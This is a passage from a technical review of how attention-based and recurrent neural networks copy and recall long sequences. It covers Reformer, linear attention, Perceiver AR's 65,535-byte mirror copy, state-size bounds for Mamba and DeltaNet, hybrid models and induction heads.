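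Kitaev and colleagues relied on the fact that softmax gives most of the weight to the few keys with the highest scores. Their network, Reformer, is designed to find those keys without computing the other scores. It multiplies each vector x by a random matrix R and uses the position of the largest entry in the combined list [xR; −xR] as the vector's bucket number. Vectors that point in similar directions usually land in the same bucket.

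Reformer uses the same vector, apart from its length, for a token's query and key, so that matching tokens are likely to share a bucket. It sorts the tokens by bucket, cuts the sorted list into chunks, and lets each token attend to tokens from its bucket in its own chunk and the one before. Because matching tokens sometimes land in different buckets by chance, Reformer can repeat the procedure with several random matrices, and a pair needs to share a bucket in only one round.

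In the duplication test, Kitaev and colleagues used straight copies of 511 symbols with 127 possible values, or about 3,570 bits. A zero before each half brought the total to 1,024 tokens. They trained networks with one layer and four heads for 150,000 steps, then tested each with different kinds of attention. The figures are token accuracies for the second half:

| Trained with | Tested with full attention | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
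|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 52.5% | 76.9% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 1 round | 0.8% | 77.9% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 rounds | 0.8% | 86.8% | 98.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 rounds | 0.8% | 91.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

Most of the errors seem to come from hashing that separates a symbol from its source. The network trained with one round failed on 22.1% of symbols when tested with one round. If each further round were an independent chance to find the source, accuracy would be 95.1% with two rounds and 99.8% with four, close to the measured 94.8% and 99.6%. The network trained with full attention improves less than this calculation predicts, so some of its matching pairs must be much harder to hash together than others.

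Networks trained with hashing scored 0.8% when tested with full attention, about the rate for random guessing among 127 symbols, so they evidently depended on the hashing. Even the best results can leave errors in many strings. If errors are independent, a token accuracy of 99.9% means that only about 60% of 511-symbol strings are copied perfectly.

All the strings had the same length, so each symbol reappeared exactly 512 tokens later. With only one layer, a key encodes its own symbol and position but not its neighbours, so the network can't search for the symbols that came before the one it needs and has to find the source by position. The test therefore shows that hashing can preserve a lookup at a fixed distance of 512 tokens.

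### The linear Transformer: attention with a fixed-size state

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential of the score with a product φ(q)·φ(k). The function φ turns each entry x into x + 1 if x is positive and e^x if it isn't, so the weights stay positive. Because the query and key are now separate factors, the layer can add up the contributions of all the keys once and reuse the sum for every query:

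```
S(i) = S(i−1) + φ(k(i)) · v(i)ᵀ
z(i) = z(i−1) + φ(k(i))
o(i) = φ(q(i))ᵀ · S(i) / (φ(q(i)) · z(i))
```

S is a matrix and z is a vector, and neither grows with the input, so the layer is now a recurrent network with a fixed-size state and its cost is proportional to n. It also lacks the exponential that makes it easy for softmax attention to focus sharply. In softmax attention, a token whose score is 16.4 higher than another's gets about 13 million times the weight. In the linear version, the weight grows only in proportion to φ(q)·φ(k).

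Katharopoulos and colleagues tested copying on sequences of at most 128 tokens, using ten different symbols. Even if all 128 tokens were symbols to be copied, they would carry no more than 425 bits. They trained networks with four layers and eight heads, and reported the loss during training. The network with linear attention learned smoothly and ended at the same loss as the one with softmax attention. It did better than Reformer, whose hashing adds noise.

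*Momentum Transformer* (2022) reran the test with the same settings, and the results were less favourable to the linear Transformer. Softmax attention learned fastest, and the linear Transformer ended with a higher training loss than two modified versions that add a momentum term to its state. The linear layer can evidently learn short copies, but more slowly. Neither experiment is strong evidence about longer copies, because the payload is so small compared with the state. With keys and values of 32 numbers each, a single head's state holds 1,056 numbers, or about 34,000 bits.

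Katharopoulos and colleagues also measured how long an input each method could process on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. Softmax attention ran out of memory beyond 4,096 tokens and Reformer beyond 16,384. The linear version was faster and used less memory at every length tested, up to 65,536 tokens. More efficient attention could thus already run on inputs far longer than the 128 and 1,024 tokens of the copy tests.

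### How Perceiver AR reads a long input

In *Perceiver AR*, a 2022 article for general readers, Hawthorne, Jaegle and colleagues put the practical limit for deep transformers at about 2,048 tokens. Their network keeps exact softmax attention but computes it for far fewer queries. AR stands for autoregressive, meaning the network predicts each token from the ones before it.

Let the input have M tokens. The network works in three stages:

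```
cross-attention    N queries (the last N tokens), M keys and values (all tokens)
self-attention     N queries, N keys and values, repeated for L layers
output             N predictions, one for each of the last N tokens
```

The cross-attention produces N vectors, called latents. Each latent combines one of the last N tokens with what that token's query retrieves from the input. The later layers process only the latents, which exchange information through ordinary self-attention. After the last layer, the latent at position p predicts the token at position p + 1. Both kinds of attention use a causal mask, so no latent receives information from a token after its own.

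A small mirror copy shows what each latent has to retrieve. Take the payload 5 1 8 3 again, with a start token at position 0 and an end token after the copy:

```
position    0      1 2 3 4    5 6 7 8    9
token       start  5 1 8 3    3 8 1 5    end
```

With three latents, at positions 6, 7 and 8, the network has to make the following predictions:

| Latent's position | Its own token | Token to predict | Position of the source |
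|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | end | none needed |

None of the source bytes is among the latents, so the cross-attention has to retrieve them, which leaves the later layers little to compute.

The copy experiment used M = 131,072, N = 1,024 and L = 6. Counting every pair of a query and a key, including those the mask removes, one pass through the network costs:

| Part | Calculation | Pairs |
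|---|---|---|
| Perceiver AR, cross-attention | 131,072 × 1,024 | 134 million |
| Perceiver AR, self-attention | 6 × 1,024² | 6 million |
| Six ordinary transformer layers | 6 × 131,072² | 103 billion |

Perceiver AR needs about 730 times fewer pairs than an ordinary transformer. Each extra layer adds a million pairs, compared with 17 billion in the ordinary transformer. But one pass through Perceiver AR gives 1,024 predictions, while the ordinary transformer gives one for each of the 131,072 tokens. The reduction is therefore greatest in training, where the network can learn from a sample of the predictions in each sequence, and much smaller when the experimenter needs all of them.

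Hawthorne and colleagues also measured how long an input each model could train on with their hardware. With six layers, the ordinary transformer ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens. Transformer-XL, which stores its layers' outputs for earlier parts of the input and reuses them when processing later tokens, reached 8,192. Perceiver AR reached 65,536, and more than 100,000 with further optimisation.

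### The mirror-copy experiment

Each sequence consisted of a start token, 65,535 random bytes, the same bytes in reverse, and an end token:

1 + 65,535 + 65,535 + 1 = 131,072

The network had 1,024 latents, each a vector of 1,024 numbers, and six self-attention layers. Hawthorne and colleagues trained it for 25,000 steps with 4,096 sequences per step, or about 102 million sequences in total. That is 13 trillion tokens if every sequence was full length.

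Each of the 1,024 latents gave one training target, so each sequence provided targets for only a sixty-fourth of its second half. The latents presumably covered different parts of the second half in different sequences, because the network later had to predict all of it.

Even the cross-attention was too large to compute at once. With 16 heads, it has 2.1 billion attention weights per sequence, which take up 8 GB at 32 bits each. Hawthorne and colleagues split the heads into four groups and computed one group at a time, which cut the memory for these weights to a quarter but slowed training.

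In a test on 12 new sequences, Perceiver AR predicted every mirrored byte and end token correctly, a total of 12 × 65,536 = 786,432 tokens.

Since each pass gives only 1,024 predictions, the evaluation had to move the latents through the second half in steps. Unless they stated otherwise, Hawthorne and colleagues moved the latents by half their number in each step, here 512 tokens. Successive passes overlap, so the evaluation can use the later 512 predictions of each pass, which have at least 512 latents before them. One sequence then takes 128 passes and 18 billion pairs, still about a sixth as many pairs as a single pass through six ordinary layers.

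The evaluation uses teacher forcing, which makes little difference when the score is perfect. In Hawthorne and colleagues' generation procedure, the latents refill in halves, so each new token has about as many preceding latents as in the evaluation.

Twelve strings are a small sample for estimating exact-copy accuracy. A network that copied only 78% of strings perfectly would still get all 12 right about one time in twenty. The evidence for per-token accuracy is much stronger. With no errors in 786,432 predictions, the true error rate is very likely below 1 in 260,000, if errors are independent.

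### How far back the network had to reach

The distance between a payload byte and its copy takes every odd value from 1 for the last byte to 131,069 for the first, a pattern of odd distances found in any mirror copy without a delimiter. A straight copy in the same format would have a constant distance of 65,535.

Hawthorne and colleagues give the maximum copy distance as 2^17 − 2, or 131,070, but the maximum for a payload byte is 131,069. Their figure matches the distance from the start token to the last mirrored byte. The difference does not affect the result.

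The mirror order matters more, because it includes many short distances. A network limited to the last 2,048 tokens could still copy 1,024 bytes, about 1.6% of the string, but would have to guess the rest. In each string, 15,535 bytes, or 24%, come from more than 100,000 tokens back. Perceiver AR correctly predicted all 186,420 of these bytes across the 12 test strings, which is good support for the paper's claim that it can recognise patterns over at least 100,000 tokens.

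### Finding each byte by its position

Perceiver AR's only practical way to find the right byte is by position. The cross-attention is the only layer that reads the distant input, and no earlier layer has combined the tokens with their neighbours. Each key therefore depends on a single byte and its position, and each query on the latest byte and its position. A search for the latest byte's value would find about 256 matches among 65,535 random bytes, and would return that same value instead of the byte next to it.

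For this experiment, Hawthorne and colleagues added a fixed code for each token's absolute position to its vector, as in the original transformer. The code for position p consists of pairs (cos ωp, sin ωp) with many speeds ω, as in Henaff's clock.

This code suits a mirror copy of fixed length. A latent at position p has to predict the byte at p + 1, whose source is at position C − p, with C = 131,070. In the small example, C is 8, and the latent at position 6 reads from position 2. Standard trigonometry gives the code of the source from the code of the latent:

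```
cos ω(C − p) = cos ωC · cos ωp + sin ωC · sin ωp
sin ω(C − p) = sin ωC · cos ωp − cos ωC · sin ωp
```

Since C is the same for every sequence, cos ωC and sin ωC are constants. A trained matrix can store them and turn the code of any position p into the code of C − p. If this code is the query, its dot product with the key at position j is a sum of terms cos ω(C − p − j). Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at j = C − p, the position of the source. One head can therefore find every byte in the string with the same matrix. Hawthorne and colleagues didn't examine the trained network's heads, so we don't know whether it learned exactly this rule.

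Most of the other Perceiver AR experiments used rotary encodings, which make the positional part of a score depend only on the distance between two tokens. That is enough for a straight copy of fixed length, because the source is always the same distance back. In a mirror copy, the distance grows by two with every output, so a head can't locate the source from relative distance alone.

### How much training signal the network needs

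An ordinary transformer predicts every token of its input in one pass, so it gets a training target from each. Perceiver AR gets only as many targets as it has latents. To see whether this matters, Hawthorne and colleagues trained smaller networks, with one self-attention layer, on copy sequences of 8,192 tokens. They varied the number of latents and the batch size, which is the number of sequences per training step:

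| Sequences per step | Latents | Targets per step | Copies the test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 65,536 | no |
| 64 | 2,048 | 131,072 | yes |
| 128 | 1,024 | 131,072 | yes |
| 128 | 2,048 | 262,144 | yes |

The network with 128 sequences and 1,024 latents reached a reported 100% accuracy on the second half after 25,000 steps. With 64 sequences and the same number of latents, accuracy stayed below 1%. Random guessing would give 0.4%, so that network had learned almost nothing about which earlier byte to copy.

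Doubling either number turned complete failure into success, which suggests that the number of targets per step decides the outcome. The network trained with twice the batch size had the same design as the one that failed, so the failed network could have represented a solution. Its training failed to find one, as happened with the LSTM on long delays. However, the paper gives one result for each combination and doesn't show whether more training steps or a different random start would have let the failed network succeed.

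The main experiment had 4.2 million targets per step, 32 times as many as the smallest successful run, and its strings were 16 times as long. If the targets were spread evenly, each position in the second half of the string received 64 targets per step, compared with 32 in the smallest successful runs and 16 in the failed one. The copy of 65,535 bytes therefore depended on a very large batch as well as on the architecture.

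### Comparison with the NTM and the DNC

Hawthorne and colleagues present their experiment as a successor to the copy tasks used for the NTM and the DNC. They write that these networks copied "random 2^6- or 2^8-bit inputs" nearly perfectly up to about length 50, while Perceiver AR was perfect at 2^16.

The stated input sizes are a mistake. The earlier networks copied vectors of 6 and 8 bits, which have 2^6 and 2^8 possible values. A 2^8-bit input would hold 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Perceiver AR's payload was also one byte short of 2^16.

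The figure of 50 is roughly fair to the examples in the first NTM paper, but it understates what these designs can do. Aleš's NTM copied nearly all strings of 120 vectors perfectly, and Graves and colleagues trained the DNC on strings of up to 100. The full comparison looks like this:

| | NTM, 2014 | DNC, 2016 | Perceiver AR, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | straight | straight | mirror |
| Bits per symbol | 8 | 6 | 8 |
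| Lengths in training | 1 to 20 | 1 to 100 | 65,535 |
| Longest reported test | 120 | 100 | 65,535 |
| Longest payload in bits | 960 | 600 | 524,280 |
| Ratio of test to training length | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Perceiver AR copied 546 times as much data as the NTM and 874 times as much as the DNC. Counted in symbols, its sequence was about 1,300 times as long as a sequence of 50.

The jump shows that softmax attention can single out one token among more than 100,000 and can learn to do so from a small sample of targets. Neither was obvious beforehand, because at the start of training a head spreads its weight over the whole input, and the one useful byte makes up a tiny part of what it retrieves.

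The jump is much weaker evidence of how well the networks store information. An NTM has to write each vector into its memory matrix, avoid overwriting it and find it again, whereas Perceiver AR keeps the whole input available. Its 1,024 latents don't have to store the random bytes, because each one reads the single byte it needs. A fair test of storage would give the networks equally large memories, but the NTM's matrix had only 128 locations.

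Perceiver AR also kept its place in the string differently from the NTM. Graves and colleagues gave the NTM blank input during recall, and a single slip of its read head displaced every later vector. Perceiver AR received the correct earlier bytes, but the code that numbered every token helped more. Each prediction starts from that code, not from the location of the previous read, so one wrong lookup would not shift the next.

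The NTM also trained on strings of many lengths, and its procedure works for any string that fits in memory. Perceiver AR was trained only on payloads of 65,535 bytes, with no delimiter to mark their end. If it learned that the source is at position 131,070 − p, that rule is wrong for every other length. With a payload one byte shorter, the source would be at 131,068 − p, and the network would read every byte from two positions too far along.

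## How much a fixed-size state can copy

A recurrent network, unlike Perceiver AR, has only its state to work from during recall. Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit on copying for every network with a fixed-size state, including LSTMs, Mamba and linear attention.

### The counting bound

Suppose the state has b bits and the payload has n symbols, each with K equally likely values. The network reads the payload and the delimiter, then writes the copy, always choosing its most probable token. The state at the delimiter determines the first output token. That token and the state determine the next state, which determines the second token, and so on. Each state therefore leads to exactly one output string.

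With b bits of state, the network can therefore write at most 2^b different strings. There are K^n possible payloads, and the network can copy a payload only if it is one of the strings it can write. So

probability of an exact copy ≤ 2^b / K^n = 2^(b − n·log2 K)

A two-bit state can produce at most four output strings, but there are eight possible payloads of three binary symbols, so at least half of the copies are wrong. Each bit by which the state is too small for the payload halves the maximum fraction of strings it can copy, so a state that is ten bits too small copies fewer than one in a thousand.

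The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the amount of computation. The parameters are the same for every payload, so they contain no information about which one the network has just read. If the network has several recurrent layers, b is the total for all of them.

The bound applies to exact copies, not to token accuracy. A network with half the bits needed for an exact copy could store the first half of a long string and guess the rest. It would get more than half the tokens right but almost never copy the whole string.

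The 65,535 random bytes in the Perceiver AR experiment contain 524,280 bits, just under 64 KiB. For comparison, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained language models with about 340 million parameters and 20 recurrent layers. The state of each layer consists of 131,072 numbers:

| State | Bits, at 32 per number | Multiple of the payload |
|---|---|---|
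| One layer | 4.2 million | 8 |
| All 20 layers | 84 million | 160 |

At four bits per number, a single layer could hold the payload with eight bits to spare. The bound therefore doesn't rule out such a model copying the whole string.

### Unused room

Copying requires a large enough state, but the network must also learn to encode different payloads as distinguishable states and to output the symbols in order.

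The Mamba model that failed just beyond its training length of 50 letters had far more capacity in its state than the string required. It had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a state dimension of 32, which is how many numbers a Mamba layer keeps for each of its inner channels (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*). There are usually twice as many channels as the model is wide, which gives 65,536 numbers per layer and about 1.6 million in total. At 32 bits each, that is about 50 million bits, while a string of 51 random letters takes only 240.

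Jelassi and colleagues tried state dimensions from 16 to 256 and got the best results with 32. Making the state eight times larger did not help, which is further evidence that the state's size wasn't limiting the model.

### Copying by looking up short contexts

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. Their construction uses content-based addressing, storing each payload token under a key made from the c tokens before it. During recall, the network uses the last c tokens it wrote as the query and outputs the token stored under the matching key. They call this hashing because the network condenses each group of c tokens into one vector.

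The first layer collects the preceding tokens. Each of its heads can only see a fixed number of recent tokens and averages them with equal weights. Two such averages are enough to isolate a single earlier token:

```
token t steps back = (t + 1) · average of the last t + 1 tokens
                     − t · average of the last t tokens
```

The second layer compares the query with all the keys. A complete match scores highest, and a large scaling factor makes softmax put almost all the weight on it. The first c tokens of the copy lack a complete preceding context, so the construction finds them by their position after the delimiter.

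The method works if no context of c tokens occurs twice in the payload. Take the string 5 1 8 3 1 6. With c = 1, the network can't tell whether 8 or 6 should follow a 1. With c = 2, the contexts 5 1 and 3 1 are different, and the copy succeeds. In a random string, the probability of a repeated context is less than n²/K^c. For 65,535 random bytes, this gives:

| Context length c | Probability of a repeat is below |
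|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.0015% |

Five bytes of context are therefore enough to copy more than 99% of such strings. Each additional byte makes the limit 256 times smaller, so the context only has to grow logarithmically with the string's length. The network's width grows in proportion to the context.

The transformer still needs enough memory to hold the payload, but its memory grows with the input. The transformers in the experiments had 12 layers and a width of 1,024, and kept a key and a value for each token in each layer, or 24,576 numbers per token. After 64 tokens, the transformer has stored as many numbers as Mamba's state contains, and after 1,000 tokens about 16 times as many.

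### The experiments of 2024

The transformers and the Mamba models had about 160 million parameters each. The LSTM had 40 million, because Jelassi and colleagues could not train a larger one. Mamba's need for extra training examples grew with the length of the strings:

| Longest training string | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 30 letters | 10 times as many examples as a transformer | 100 times as many |
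| 300 letters | 100 times as many | did not learn |

At 300 letters, the LSTM did not get better at copying even individual characters. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated passages in the test strings, the results suggested that the best transformer was matching contexts of about five tokens, much as in their construction.

They then tested pretrained language models from the Pythia family of transformers, which had 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Mamba models of similar sizes. Both families were trained on the same text and used the same tokenizer. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text.

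In the copy test, the prompt contained a passage twice and then the passage's first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. The smallest Pythia model copied natural text much better than the largest Mamba. The gap was even wider on strings of random letters, which the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia copied almost perfectly. Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to store the passages.

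In two further tests, the models had to find one item in a longer text. In the first, they read a list of random names and phone numbers, then had to give the number for one name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba, which had almost seven times as many parameters. In the second, the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba answered questions about a paragraph. They did equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. This test used only 50 questions for each range of lengths.

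The proof applies to any network with a fixed-size state, but the experiments covered only an LSTM and early Mamba models with standard training. Later work measured how much such states can hold when models are trained specifically for recall, and also combined recurrent layers with attention.

### How stored items interfere

DeltaNet is a variant of linear attention that changes how items enter the matrix S. Before it stores a value under a key, it checks what the matrix already returns for that key and writes only the difference. Without the scaling that some versions add, the rules for a key k, a value v and a query q are:

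```
linear attention    S ← S + k · vᵀ
DeltaNet            S ← S + β · k · (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ
read                o = Sᵀq
```

The number β, which DeltaNet computes from the token, sets how much of the difference it writes. Suppose the network stores v1 under the key k1, then v2 under k2. Both keys have length 1, their dot product is 0.6, and β is 1. Reading the two items back gives:

| Query | Linear attention | DeltaNet |
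|---|---|---|
| k1 (older item) | v1 + 0.6·v2 | 0.64·v1 + 0.6·v2 |
| k2 (newer item) | v2 + 0.6·v1 | v2 |

Linear attention returns each value with some of the other mixed in. DeltaNet returns the newer value exactly but distorts the older one. If the keys were at right angles, both methods would return both values exactly. But at most d keys with d entries can all be at right angles to one another, so a string that needs more than d keys will cause some interference.

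Koren and colleagues analysed how this interference affects Mamba in associative recall, a task in which the model reads key-value pairs and must then give the value for a key. They found that trained Mamba models solve the task much as linear attention does. A short convolution combines each value with the key before it, and the state stores the pair in compressed form. Because the compressed keys are only nearly orthogonal, every other pair adds a small error to the answer.

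These errors have different signs and mostly cancel out, so their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of pairs. For a simplified one-layer Mamba, Koren and colleagues showed that the state must contain a number of entries proportional to

number of pairs × log(vocabulary size)

and that this is also enough for a high probability of success. The product is proportional to the number of bits in the stored values, so the requirement grows at the same rate as the counting bound. To guarantee success on every possible input, including those where the errors all add up, their construction needs a state that grows with the square of this product.

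### Measured copying capacity, 2026

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how many tokens a state can hold in practice. They trained networks with a single recurrent layer to copy random tokens, and tested them with teacher forcing. They froze the state during recall so that the copied tokens couldn't overwrite the originals.

With 4,096 possible tokens and S numbers in the state, the networks copied about S/30 tokens correctly. Each token carries 12 bits, so this is about 0.4 bits per number in the state, far below the 32 bits that a number can store. Six kinds of layer with states of equal size came within about 6% of each other, but they differed more in which tokens they copied correctly. DeltaNet and its relatives copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, which fits the damage to older items in the example above. Linear attention was slightly better on the first 16.

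In a related test of associative recall, Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million without changing the size of the state. Recall stayed about the same in most cases, which agrees with the counting bound, where only the state matters.

They then trained single layers with the same state size as those of their language models. These layers had to copy 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Some of them also had decay factors, which shrink the old contents of the state at every step:

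| Layer | Decay factors | Token accuracy | Tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 91.4% | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | none | 90.4% | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 88.0% | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention | one per head | 83.7% | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention | one per channel | 66.8% | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per channel | 48.5% | 1,988 |

The 3,743 tokens carry about 56,000 bits, again about 0.43 bits per number in the state. At that rate, the 65,535 bytes in the Perceiver AR experiment would need 1.2 million numbers, or more than nine such layers. Even then, about one token in twelve would be wrong. The model has 20 layers, but these experiments don't show whether several layers can learn to divide a string between them.

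The last two layers in the table did worse because much of their state lost its contents almost immediately. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that 31% of the channels in gated linear attention and 44% of those in Kimi Delta Attention lost half their contents in less than one token. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion. Kimi Delta Attention had 72 of 128 channels per head left for long-term storage, or 56%, and its accuracy was 54% of DeltaNet's. The layers with one factor per head learned to keep that factor very close to 1.

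### DeltaNet and natural text

Lindqvist and Orvieto also compared two full language models, one with DeltaNet layers and one with softmax attention. Both were trained on ordinary web text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. In the test, a passage appeared twice in a row, and each model predicted the tokens of the second copy with teacher forcing.

Because the passages were natural text, a model could guess many of these tokens without remembering them. To measure this, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the test without the first copy. The model still received the correct earlier words but had never seen the passage before. The difference between the two scores is the benefit of having read the passage once.

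When the passages were 2,048 tokens long, both copies fit within the training length, and softmax attention predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly, compared with 56% for DeltaNet. With 4,096-token passages, DeltaNet's accuracy fell to about 50%, close to its score without the first copy, so having the exact answer in its input gave it almost no benefit. Softmax attention's accuracy fell to 33%, but at this length the second copy lay beyond the positions it had seen in training.

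Next, Lindqvist and Orvieto fine-tuned both models, which means that they trained them further, on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens:

| DeltaNet, passages of 4,096 tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| With the first copy | about 50% | 99.8% |
| Without the first copy | 49.4% | 22.4% |

After fine-tuning, DeltaNet copied with 99.8% accuracy. In the control, it could predict only 22.4% of the tokens from the earlier words, so most of that accuracy must come from its memory of the passage. Fine-tuning did not change the size of the state, so the state already had enough capacity, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it. Softmax attention copied perfectly at every length up to 4,096.

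After more training on longer passages, DeltaNet reached 98% token accuracy at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768. Few of these copies can have been exact. If errors are independent, a model with 99.8% accuracy on 4,096 tokens copies only about one passage in 3,600 without error. Copy training also made the model much worse at predicting new text, where its score fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text provides too little practice in recall. They found that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same text, which is where looking back should help most. To provide more practice, they repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. When they did both in the last fifth of training, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average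 of 18.5 percentage points across four kinds of recurrent layer, but the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Hybrid models

Jelassi and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by recommending hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, proved when a small hybrid can do better than either kind of layer alone. One of their tasks has the same name as the selective copying task in the Mamba paper but a different definition. In the Mamba version, the model has to output all the payload symbols and leave out the filler. Here it has to output a single token. The sequence contains ordinary tokens and number tokens from #1 to #N. The model must find the last number token and count that many places back from the end of the sequence:

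```
position    1   2   3   4   5   6   7
token       a   #4  c   b   a   d   c       answer: b
```

The last number token is #4, and the fourth token from the end is b.

A purely recurrent model has difficulty because the number token may come at the end. By then, the state must contain the last N tokens, since the model may have to output any of them. Storing them takes about N·log2 M bits if the vocabulary has M ordinary tokens. In a transformer with sliding-window attention, each token attends to only a limited number of earlier ones. The last number token may be far back, so the combined windows of all the layers must reach across nearly the whole sequence.

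The hybrid in the proof has one Mamba layer and one attention layer. The Mamba layer stores the latest number token and passes it to every later position. The attention layer uses this number to attend the right distance back, which requires a window of only about N tokens.

This window still has to hold N tokens, so the hybrid needs about as much working memory as a purely recurrent model needs under the counting argument. But it needs far fewer parameters than that model, because an attention window can grow without making the network wider. It also uses less memory than sliding-window attention, and the saving is largest when the sequence is much longer than N. The counting bound also limits the hybrid's ability to copy a whole random string, because its window and state together are still a fixed-size memory.

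In experiments with two-layer networks, hybrids with about 2,000 parameters solved the task perfectly, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached only about 90% accuracy. The hybrids lost this advantage when the attention layer came first. Cooper and colleagues compared the models by parameter count, not by memory, and note that their theory covers only synthetic tasks and restricted kinds of attention.

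Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* that the best order of attention and recurrent layers depends on the task. Suppose the input is a list of tokens, then the position of the one to recall, then a long stretch of blanks before the answer. If the attention layer comes first, it can look up the token as soon as the position appears, and the recurrent layer has to carry only that token across the blanks. With the recurrent layer first, the state would have to carry most of the list.

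Some large language models now also combine attention with recurrence. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs Mamba and attention side by side. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using a version of each model with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They let the model read a text, deleted either the vectors stored by attention or the recurrent state, and then asked a question.

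With only the attention vectors, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value or an item in a list. With only the recurrent state, accuracy on these tasks fell to zero, even for lists short enough to fit easily in it. When the task was to follow an instruction about which language to use, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy with only the recurrent state, compared with about 1% with only the attention vectors.

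Deleting half of a model's memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention vectors from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first text in the language requested by the second. These hybrids had evidently learned to rely on attention for exact recall, although recurrent models without attention can do some exact recall.

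### When a summary is enough

The capacity limit may matter less in practice because most uses of a language model don't require it to repeat everything it has read. The limit is also strictest for random strings. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, a softmax model's average loss on most tokens of web text was about 3.4 bits, while a random token from the same vocabulary carries 15 bits. A state that stored only what the model couldn't predict could in principle hold about four times as many tokens of web text as random tokens.

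A small state can also be enough if the model is given what to look for in advance. Jelassi and colleagues tested this with two versions of a lookup task, in which the model had to find a short sequence in a string and output the tokens that followed it. When the short sequence came after the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they only had to keep it in memory until it appeared in the string, and they were perfect at every length tested, doing better than two of the three transformers.

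Some tasks don't require a model to recall individual items. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small networks to track a system that moves between five hidden states, using only indirect observations. The best prediction depends on the current probability of each state, so a few numbers can summarise the whole past. Mamba did very well on this task. On associative recall with 16 pairs, where any pair might matter later, it reached 97.8% after 30 passes through the training data, while a transformer reached 100% after 12.

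When the question comes after the text, as it often does with documents and conversations, a model can't use the question to select what to keep. If the text is a phone book, the model has to keep every number, because the question could be about any of them. A state that only summarizes the text can also lead to plausible wrong answers. Afendulev and colleagues gave their hybrids a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" had been in it. The models often answered yes when they had only the recurrent state, but correctly answered no when they had only the attention vectors.

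Average scores on ordinary text can hide this weakness because few tokens depend on exact recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared four recurrent models with softmax attention. On most tokens, the recurrent models' losses were within 0.04 nats of attention's (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On the 1.7% of tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier, their losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than attention's, and the gap was wider when the earlier occurrence was more than 500 tokens back.

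## Repeated strings and the copying errors of language models

The hashing construction of Jelassi and colleagues can fail when the same context occurs twice in the payload. Transformers trained on ordinary text develop a circuit that works similarly, so repetition should cause them to make copying errors too. Two groups tested this in 2026 by asking commercial language models to copy repetitive strings.

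### Induction heads

The circuit, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail, consists of two attention heads in different layers. The first, the previous-token head, adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, attends to an earlier position whose recorded predecessor matches the latest token. It then raises the probability that the model will output the token at that position next.

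Suppose a model is copying 5 1 8 3 and has written 5 1 so far (the delimiter is left out):

```
position               1  2  3  4    5  6
token                  5  1  8  3    5  1
recorded predecessor   -  5  1  8    3  5
```

The latest token is 1. Only position 3 has 1 as its recorded predecessor, and it holds 8, the correct next token.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that, on a repeated string of random tokens, attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current context and raises the probability of those tokens. They found that such heads form abruptly, early in training, in multi-layer language models of every size they studied. Copying this way works for any pair of tokens, so a model can use it on strings unlike anything in its training data.

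In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) reproduced this development on a much simpler task. The input is a list of random vectors followed by a query that resembles one of them, and the network must output the vector that followed the match. The loss of a two-layer transformer stayed flat, dropped sharply and levelled off again. At the moment of the drop, the previous-token head appeared in the first layer and the induction head in the second. Gonon and colleagues then froze the attention layers and retrained only the input and output layers on images of handwritten characters. The network learned the new task quickly, so the circuit did not depend on the kind of data.

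An ordinary induction head would make a mirror copy repeat tokens it had already written. After the model wrote 3 8, the head would match the 8 in the payload and output the token that followed it, which is 3 again. A mirror copy needs a head that matches the context in reverse and outputs the token before the match.

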